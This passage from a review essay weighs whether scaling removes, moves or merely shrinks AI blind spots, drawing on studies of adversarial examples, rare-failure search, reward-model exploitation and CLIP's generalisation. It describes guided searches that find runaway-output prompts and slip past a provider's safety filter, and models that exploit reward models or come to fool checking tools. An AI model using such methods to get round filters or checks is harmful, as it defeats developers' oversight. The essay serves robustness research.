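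Language seems to have a much heavier tail than the example. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a is also the exponent for how fast loss falls as a network grows, which Michaud and colleagues measured at about 0.083 for a family of language models. At that value, 1,000 times the data would cut the unlearned share by only about 40%, and cutting it tenfold would take roughly ten trillion times the data. These figures may be too pessimistic because they assume scale can remove all of the loss. Subtracting the floor E first would give a larger exponent.

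The theory works well on data built to suit it, but the evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues made a dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed the formula. Networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, each quite suddenly, while the total loss fell smoothly. In real language, word frequencies do have a long tail, with the k-th most common word appearing with a frequency of roughly 1/k (*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, 2025). Michaud and colleagues also sorted a small language model's correct predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same skill. The theory predicted that the clusters' sizes would fall off with an exponent of 1.08. They measured about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. For most tokens, though, predictions improved gradually over several model sizes rather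 than in one jump. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Smooth scaling laws don't prove that there is a long tail of skills either. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments in which loss followed a power law although the data had no such structure. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The quantization model's exact numbers may well be wrong, but if some needed skills are rare enough, a finite dataset will still miss them.

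### Errors close to almost every input

A model with a very low error rate can still make errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A network had to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space was on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

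Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when they searched for errors on the inner sphere, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. Suppose a model errs on 1% of the sphere. To keep those errors as far as possible from typical points, we would gather them into a cap around the north pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover even 1% of the surface, so it is still close to nearly everything. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer on average. The greatest possible average distance is approximately

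Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where

- μ is the error rate on the sphere;
- d is the number of dimensions;
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit on the distance from a typical input to the nearest error is 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, it is 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues measured networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and all came close to this limit. The limit applies to every design on this task, so a network that has reached it can only increase the distance substantially by making far fewer errors.

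Geometry constrains errors on real images less than errors on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of handwritten digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore doesn't force the network's errors to be that close, and better training could move them away without lowering the error rate. Zhao doubts that the sphere result alone explains the weaknesses of image classifiers, because photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

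Photographs may instead occupy something like a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out that many directions lead off such a surface, and that a classifier can be right everywhere on it and wrong just beside it. They also prove that improving a classifier's resistance to adversarial changes under one measure of distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel, can reduce its resistance under another, such as the total change to the image. This trade-off is closer to the balloon than the sphere result is, although it concerns how developers make a model robust and not how large the model is.

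### Gaps that remain and gaps that open

Most of this supports the claim that gaps remain, but doesn't show that new ones must open. In the quantization model, scale only removes failures. Zou and colleagues assume this, reasoning that extra resources shouldn't make performance on any pattern worse, so their argument can't be evidence that blind spots move. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might instead change what networks learn altogether, rather than add to it.

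Some evidence suggests that scaling removes blind spots in a consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to copy text first, then to do things like capitalise words, and much later to do multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. If larger models follow the same order but get further, smaller models should also fail at most of the tasks that larger models can't do. However, the study compared whole tasks, and two models that are 80% accurate on the same task can fail on different questions. The order was also consistent only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy,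 and not at a fraction of each model's own best score.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can introduce errors into a network that had none. They set up a network by hand so that it classified every point on both spheres correctly, then trained it in the usual way. Its average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 training steps a search could find errors. Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it could fall as the network became more confident about typical points, even though this made it misclassify some very rare ones. A falling loss is therefore compatible with new failures, though in this case they came from further training of one network, not from using a larger one.

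The structural argument implies that larger models still have blind spots. The conclusion that those blind spots move requires a further premise, that a larger model summarizes the data differently from a smaller one rather than just more fully. Retraining alone also changes which blind spots a model has, and the structural argument can't show whether scale increases or reduces that change.

### When the data do pick out the rule

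The argument also fails if training finds the exact rule, as it did for clock arithmetic. Gilmer and colleagues saw this on the spheres with a network whose boundary between the two classes was always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A separate coefficient set how far it was stretched along each of its 500 axes. The network classified every point correctly if all the coefficients were between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After 50 million training points, all 500 were in that range, so an adversary had no errors to find.

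When trained on only a million points, the ellipsoid network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were wrong. At a typical point, the coefficients that were too large offset those that were too small, but an adversary could find points where they didn't. Training on 50 million points removed this blind spot completely, as the opposing camp would expect. But the ordinary network described above kept its errors after training on the same number of points. The difference was in the design, since the ellipsoid network could represent the right answer simply.

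Few developers will get a network that learns the exact rule, and an ordinary test may not show whether theirs has. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of each point's coordinates and still be wrong only about once in 10^14 cases. Errors that rare would not show up in a random test. A network can therefore still be far from the exact rule long after its measured accuracy has stopped improving.

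### All possible worlds, and people

A more sweeping argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. They show that all learners do equally well on inputs they haven't seen when results are averaged over every possible world, with each world equally likely. If eight of ten yes-or-no questions appear in the training data, the other two have four possible combinations of answers, each representing a possible world. Whatever it predicts, a learner of any size gets one of the two right on average across those four worlds.

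Like Zhao's proof about two worlds, this argument leaves out whatever ties unseen answers to seen ones. If all worlds are equally likely, disorderly ones dominate the average because they vastly outnumber orderly ones. But we have good reason to think we live in an orderly world, where a learner that extends the patterns it has seen beats one that doesn't. The theorems show that every learner needs some assumption about unseen inputs, but not that the assumptions built into large networks are bad.

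People are finite learners too, and they have gaps. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who used adversarial training to make image classifiers more robust, then searched for image changes that still fooled the classifiers. The changes were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs. They also altered the judgments of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. If finite learning always leaves gaps, a gap in a model doesn't show that it has failed to learn a concept that people have.

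The essay takes this result as a hint that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. The result fits better with a 2018 reply to him from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data. If Christiano was right, the success would still depend on adversarial training as well as scale.

The structural argument also doesn't easily explain the most puzzling feature of AI blind spots, which is that people often find the inputs easy. It predicts failures on inputs that are rare in the training data, but rare inputs aren't necessarily easy. In Bhatia's puzzle they happen to be, because a nearly solved board is both the simplest to finish and the least likely to come up at random. Something similar may be true of ordinary text, since people seldom write down what they expect every reader to know.

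## The view that blind spots shrink but can still be found by searching

Other researchers expect scale to make failures rarer but not eliminate them. If they are right, how much the remaining blind spots matter depends on who is looking for them and how hard. Gleave made the fullest case for this view in 2023, though much of the argument is simple arithmetic.

### How many tries it takes

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, n independent tries find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose scaling cuts p from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would go from seeing a failure about every seven weeks to seeing one about every 137 years. But a program that makes a million tries would still have a 63% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance with three million.

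Ordinary use of popular models can trigger rare failures, even without an adversary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day.

Developers who test at random need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to find out whether its car was good enough.

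Defenders have to find every failure, because an attacker needs only one. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of a program with a million bugs. After a year, a lone attacker has found one bug and the defenders' huge testing operation has found 100,000, so the chance that the defenders have found the attacker's bug is only 10%. They will find it within ten years, but by then the attacker will have found nine more.

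Anderson's example assumes that bugs are scattered, so different testers find different ones. If a model's failures instead fall into a few large groups, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same groups, and one good repair might fix thousands of failures.

### When clues guide the search

Failures often fall into groups. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took easy school maths problems and made about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In one of them, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Kim and colleagues built a search that starts with random variants, records which values appear in failures, and tries those values more often. In the best case, the search needed 156 times fewer tries than random testing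 to measure a failure rate with the same precision.

A search can also follow near misses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model run on for 20,000 tokens or more:

1. They gave the model 1,000 prompts, each made of 40 more or less random tokens, and measured the length of its answers.
2. They kept the 100 prompts with the longest answers and made small changes to them, accepting a change only if the answer stayed above the cut-off.
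3. They repeated this with the new set, raising the cut-off each time, until enough answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The search took four rounds and 3,700 tries on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. At first about one prompt in 3,000 produced a runaway answer, but by the last round about a third did. The search also got better at avoiding the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts but about 30% of those in the fourth round.

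Each extra round costs 900 tries and reaches failures about ten times rarer. The cost of random search grows in proportion to 1/p, while the cost of this stepwise search grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. At one cent per try, the figures would be:

| Failure rate | Random tries, on average | Cost | Stepwise tries | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 | 2,800 | $28 |
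| 1 in a million | 1 million | $10,000 | 5,500 | $55 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | $10 million | 8,200 | $82 |

Making failures a thousand times rarer therefore means a random search needs a thousand times as many samples, while a guided search may need only twice as many. The figures for guided search are optimistic because they assume that every round finds near misses that lead towards a failure. Eshra and colleagues checked their method against random sampling only for fairly common failures.

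Some failures have no near misses, such as those of a simulated human figure that Uesato and colleagues studied, which either fell or stayed standing. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have taken about three days to find a fall. They trained a second network to predict falls from records of earlier versions of the figure, which fell far more often. For each episode, they then drew many starting positions at random and ran the figure only from the one the predictor rated most dangerous. This typically found a fall within 33 episodes, or about six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

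The method works only if the final version fails in ways similar to earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can use an old model's failures to decide where to look in the new one if scale merely shrinks blind spots, but if scale moves them, those failures are a poor guide and the search takes more work.

Developers can search for failures using a model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't see. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, read this activity partway through a model's answers and make more attempts from those that seem to be heading for failure. But developers also need to know how common a failure is, and as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, finding one example doesn't show that.

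A rare blind spot is very hard to find if an attacker has no clues to where it is. Gleave offers cryptography as a hopeful precedent. Attackers broke one cipher after another for centuries, and in 1999 they broke the Data Encryption Standard of 1975, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has withstood attack since 2001. Even its shortest keys have about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and an attacker can't gradually close in on the right one because a nearly correct key is no more useful than any other wrong key. Whether AI models can be made as hard to search is an open question.

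### What a failure is worth

If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, finding a failure at random costs c/p on average, so the search is profitable only if the failure is worth more than that. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) observed that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. If scaling multiplies both the cost of an attack and its reward by ten, attackers have as much reason to try as before.

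The reward also depends on whether a failure is repeatable. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always fails, or that every input fails once in a million attempts. In the first case, an attacker who finds the input can reuse it, but in the second, each new failure takes another million attempts on average. Real models are somewhere in between. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely individual queries were to produce an unwanted answer, and found that much of the risk often came from the few most dangerous queries. The risk from the worst query rose predictably as the researchers sampled more queries. In tests of misuse, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

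### When another program does the searching

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave argued that we should expect capable models to remain vulnerable by default. As far as he knew in 2023, no machine learning system that did anything non-trivial, including superhuman Go programs, had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. He would have been surprised if attacks from 2020 still worked on the models of 2040, but he thought new attacks might well work. Human-level intelligence doesn't seem to be enough either, since people can also be manipulated, sometimes into losing everything they own to a cult.

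Gleave worried most about training that rewards one model for exploiting another, as when a language model trains against a reward model. Such training amounts to a guided search for the reward model's flaws. The adversary can be simple, since many programs that find ways to fool a network are much simpler than the network itself.

He rated the risk of exploitation as high in this case, but as low to medium when a model learns by imitating examples, because that training doesn't reward exploiting a flaw. He also rated the risk as low to medium for tools that only check a finished model. But if a model fails the check and developers keep adjusting the training until one passes, they may end up selecting a model that fools the tool.

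Gleave's personal guess was a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. He thought a later solution was most likely because he expected vulnerable AI systems to create a strong financial incentive to fix them, and more advanced AI to make the research cheaper.

In his 2024 talk, Gleave gave more weight to the other side. Some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) had not solved the problem, but more computation and data had solved other problems that had resisted over a decade of research. He called the outcome "far from obvious" and thought it might depend on the kind of attack. He thought enough adversarial training should deal with nonsense strings added to a prompt. But attempts to talk a model into playing a harmful role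 might work better on more capable models, if those models learn more misleading correlations.

The problems that scale has already solved give some reason for optimism. But most of them were about average performance, and nobody was changing the test in response to each improvement.

### Replies from both sides

People who expect scale to remove blind spots can reply that a sufficiently rare failure is gone for practical purposes. Gleave's own definition of a solution gives them some support, since it requires only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The problem would count as solved under this definition even if attackers could trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in every trade, forever.

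A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* objected that an exploitable system could also meet this definition if nobody happened to attack it. Another comment predicted that many weaknesses would remain unfixed because exploiting them wasn't worth anyone's time, until the stakes rose or attackers suddenly became more capable. So a failure can be rare enough to ignore one year and worth looking for the next, even though the model hasn't changed. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the damage a failure would do. A one-in-a-million error is harmless in a film recommendation, but Uesato and colleagues' carmaker couldn't accept one error per million miles.

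People who expect blind spots to move have a different objection, that a failure's rarity among past inputs is weak evidence that it will stay rare. Suppose a model fails on one kind of document that makes up a millionth of its inputs. If a new customer sends enough of those documents to raise their share to 1%, failures from this blind spot become 10,000 times more common.

Measured failure rates depend heavily on the inputs. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts from different models' token vocabularies, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced runaway answers to 54.5% of the prompts based on its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those based on a small Qwen model's. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also assume that the queries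 a model gets after release resemble those in the test. These are good reasons to distrust a single failure rate. But each result compares different inputs to the same model, so none of them is evidence that a larger model fails on inputs that a smaller one handles.

### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about the five questions set out at the start. The third question separates the last two views least clearly. Both predict that an attacker will get past a repair, and they differ mainly on whether the new attack is a variant of the old one that takes more effort or something unrelated. The search view makes no firm prediction on the fourth question, since an attacker can use an old mistake as easily as a new one.

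| Question | Scale removes blind spots | Scale moves them | They shrink, but a search finds them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do large models handle unfamiliar inputs? | Yes, even when the training data contain nothing similar | Mostly where the data have come to include them | Usually, with rare failures left over |
| Does size alone make a model harder to fool on purpose? | Yes, eventually enough to stop attackers | Not much, though the attacks that work will change | Somewhat, but a guided search remains affordable |
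| Does a patched weakness close? | Yes, along with its variants | Yes, but an unrelated one opens | Only partly, and variants cost more to find |
| Do larger models make new mistakes? | Few, because their failures are mostly ones that smaller models share | Many, more than retraining alone would produce | No firm prediction |
| Which published weaknesses last? | Few, even without targeted repair | Few, but new ones keep replacing them | Mainly those that only an adversary would find |

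## Do large models handle unfamiliar inputs, or has their training data come to include them?

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs and tested them on other photographs from the same collection. The classifiers did worse, often much worse, on other kinds of picture. Researchers tested this with ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, and ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them. Accuracy fell even on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in almost the same way as the originals.

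CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to have largely escaped the problem. It learns to match pictures with captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs it was no more accurate than a good ImageNet classifier, but it was far more accurate on sketches and renditions. This may not be evidence that scale removes blind spots, because CLIP's training pictures came from the web, where drawings and paintings are common, and sketches may already have been familiar to it.

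### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on sketches too. A rise in sketch accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model copes better with unfamiliar styles. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed measuring only the part of the rise that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict. If we plot the accuracy of many ImageNet-trained classifiers on a new test against their accuracy on ordinary photographs, the points lie close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

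R = A_new − L(A_old)

where

- R is the effective robustness;
- A_new is the model's accuracy on the new test, such as ImageNet-Sketch;
- A_old is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs;
- L(A_old) is the accuracy on the new test that is typical of ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same A_old.

For example, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports training a CLIP model that got 68.3% of ordinary photographs right. An ImageNet classifier with that score would get about 14% of the sketches right, but the CLIP model got 44.8%. Its effective robustness, the gap between those two sketch scores, was about 31 percentage points. If a better ImageNet classifier got 20% of the sketches right, and that was the score predicted from its accuracy on photographs, its effective robustness would still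 be zero.

The measure doesn't show where the extra accuracy comes from. The line describes classifiers that saw almost no sketches in training, and a model that saw millions of them would be above it even if it had no special ability to handle new styles. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP owed its effective robustness to the make-up of its training data, not to the captions, the training objective or the number of pictures. They didn't establish which features of the data helped.

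### Removing look-alike images

OpenAI didn't publish CLIP's training images, so researchers have studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION-400M had nothing similar, and up to 69% when it had a near duplicate.

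To find out how much these look-alikes mattered, they removed them and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For each test sketch, they measured how similar the closest ImageNet training image was.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that, about 8.3 million images in all.

After this, the sketches were only as similar to CLIP's training images as to ImageNet's. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% that the line predicts. The look-alikes therefore explained about 5 of the 36 points of effective robustness.

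This seems to favour real generalisation, but the training data still contained plenty of sketches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted the sketches of dogs that resembled it and kept sketches of cats and chairs. After the researchers had removed look-alikes for six tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions, according to a later count.

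### Removing a whole style

The later count comes from a second experiment by some of the same researchers. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the style itself from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers to do the same, and kept only the images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. This gave them 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also cleaned the test sets, because several that were meant to test renditions included photographs.

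They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The loss may be larger with every rendition removed, because the classifier that selected the training photographs was about 98% precise. Up to about a million other images could have remained in the training data, and any renditions among them would have raised CLIP's accuracy.

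More photographs didn't close the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, on most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random sample. If scale removed this blind spot, the ratio should have risen. However, all these models had the same design and size, so the experiment tested the effect of more data, not more parameters. The largest training set was also only a seventh the size of CLIP's original one.

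The model did learn something about renditions from the photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of possible labels. Models that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. So scale seems to make a new style easier to learn, though the model still needs some examples of it.

The two experiments can be reconciled. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without a similar sketch of a dog in its training data, but it does much better if the data includes other sketches. It can probably combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketching from other drawings. This fits the argument that broad data lets a model recombine what it has learned, provided that each part is somewhere in the data.

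The model trained only on photographs kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on difficult photographs, such as ObjectNet's household objects at odd angles. This could be real generalisation, or the web photographs it trained on may already have shown objects at odd angles, since nobody removed those photographs.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also invent test images that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of removing a style from the training data. An older test, ImageNet-C, distorts photographs with blur, noise and compression, which are all common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. On a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

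They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people in a darkened laboratory. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths:

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model | Best person | Average person |
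| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of matching colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
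| Stickers | Covers it with scraps of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%. These results are the best evidence here that large models can handle inputs they have almost certainly never seen. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten every model at recognising distorted images.

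Size seems to have helped. Li and colleagues tested two models trained on LAION captions and then on a larger version of ImageNet. The smaller, ViT-B, scored 36.4% on LAION-C, and ViT-H, which has about seven times as many parameters, scored 57.3%. Their scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs were much closer, at 85.4% and 88.6%. Size may not explain the whole gap on LAION-C, because ViT-H also divides each image into smaller patches, which may help with fine distortions.

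But a model can beat people on average and still have blind spots where people see well. The models' largest leads were on images where parts of the original picture stay intact or change only in brightness. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models classify such images from the bits of background still visible. A model that relies on background, such as the water around a boat, may also miss a cow on a beach. The training method may also have contributed to the lead, because the two highest-scoring models were trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which is useful preparation for recognizing objects covered in stickers.

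Familiarity still made a large difference. Without having seen the distortion, ViT-H reached 51.2% accuracy on vertical lines. After Li and colleagues trained it on some 336,000 distorted images, it reached 93.6%, while its accuracy on undistorted images in the 16 categories hardly changed.

### Classes that stay hard

Models can also become more accurate on unfamiliar images on average without improving on some kinds of object. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, examined this in CLIP and two similar families of models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They had each model list likely labels instead of giving a single answer. Using ordinary photographs, they adjusted the lists so that coverage, the percentage of lists containing the right label, was 90%.

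On ImageNet-Sketch, average coverage fell only to about 86%, but the failures were concentrated in certain classes. Coverage was below 70% in roughly one class in ten. With 50 sketches per class, that would almost never happen by chance if true coverage were 90% in every class. In the worst classes, none of the lists contained the right label.

Larger models were more accurate, but about the same share of classes fell below 70%:

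| Family | Accuracy on sketches, smallest to largest model | Classes with coverage below 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 48% to 61% | 12% to 11% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% to 67% | 12% to 13% |
| SigLIP | 66% to 73% | 10% to 11% |

Scale may still have removed some blind spots. The method adjusts each model's lists until 10% miss the right label on ordinary photographs, so the overall failure rate stays roughly constant by design and a better model gets shorter lists. The average list on sketches shrank from 27 labels for the smallest CLIP model to 15 for the largest. The last column shows only that the failures remained just as concentrated. It doesn't show whether the same classes failed at each size, which we would need to know to tell whether blind spots persisted or moved.

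More worryingly, CLIP's accuracy on photographs of a class only weakly predicted its coverage on sketches of that class, with a rank correlation of 0.14. A developer who tests only on familiar images therefore has little idea where the model will fail on unfamiliar ones.

Sharma and Dutta got a different result on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Larger models brought average coverage on these photographs closer to the 90% target, from 74% to 88% for SigLIP. Scale seems to have helped more with hard photographs than with the worst classes of sketches.

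### More data from the wrong period

The correct label for a dog is the same in a sketch as in a photo, but in records of flights or restaurant orders, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer may change over time. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight large tables of real data, with training sets of 10,000 to around ten million rows. For most of the tables, the test data came from a later period than the training data.

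More training rows usually improved predictions for the later period, but the benefit depended on which data the researchers used to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When they used rows set aside from the training period, training on more than about a million rows could improve a model's predictions for that period and worsen them for the later one. This effect was clearest for neural networks that predicted the weather, flight delays and cooking times. When they used rows from just before the later period instead, more training data usually improved predictions for the later period or left them unchanged.

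They also tested size separately by training 95,700 small networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. Larger networks did better on new rows from the training period, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On rows from the later period, larger networks showed little or no consistent improvement, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for most of the tables. These networks are tiny compared with language models, but few other experiments separate size from data so cleanly.

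Rubachev and colleagues also gave the models weather data only from late spring and tested them on July. Extra spring rows contain nothing about summer. One of the models, TabPFN 3.5, had already trained on many other tables and could forecast from the rows without further training. Its July forecasts eventually got worse as the researchers gave it more spring data, even when they added some June examples.

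### Shape without texture

People can recognise many objects from a silhouette alone, but Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers of the time could not. When the researchers disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Altering only the fine detail of the outline made the networks fail but gave people no trouble.

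The gap between models and people seems to have lasted. In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a study of over 200 networks, led by Biyu J. He of New York University. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the researchers changed the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects separately, and that every type of network did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. This result doesn't support Voss's conclusion that more data and larger models won't solve the problem. The largest networks could still trail people by much less than the others, and Voss gives no accuracy figures by size.

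Another 2026 paper, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, does measure the gap. The researchers gave objects the texture of something else and removed the shading, so that only the outline revealed the shape. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, while five leading networks classified the object by its shape in 35%. The tasks differed because the researchers told people whether to report shape or texture but gave the networks no such instruction. Even if we count either answer as correct, the networks were right only 61% of the time.

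These results fit the pattern in LAION-C. Models were far ahead of people on images that kept patches of the original detail. Models and people did about equally well on glitched images and vertical lines, which destroy most of the texture, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. How well a model handles an unfamiliar image may depend more on whether the image keeps the cues the model relies on than on how unusual the image is.

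If so, changing what a model relies on could help more than adding data. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that convolutional networks will favour texture however much data they train on. These networks are an older design that builds up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The argument doesn't cover transformers, which many newer models use.

The training method matters too. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained models to generate the images in each class, then chose the class whose model best accounted for a new image. A model that has to account for the whole image can't learn only the background. On a test in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a seabird on land, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 32% for an ordinary classifier to 79%. On tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in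 the training data, it rose from 78% to 91%. The researchers trained all the models from scratch on the same data, so the gains didn't come from adding the unfamiliar examples to the training set. On a test of online comments, however, the method raised accuracy on the hardest group from 53% to 61% but lowered average accuracy from 91% to 80%.

### When the reason matters

People who expect scale to remove blind spots can reply that it doesn't matter why an input stopped being unfamiliar. Someone sorting a collection of drawings needs a model that recognises drawings, and CLIP recognises them much better than its predecessors did. People have also seen thousands of drawings by adulthood, so it seems unfair to call a model's ability an illusion because it learned from examples. This reply seems right for inputs that are already common on the web, because users benefit whether or not the model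 saw similar inputs in training.

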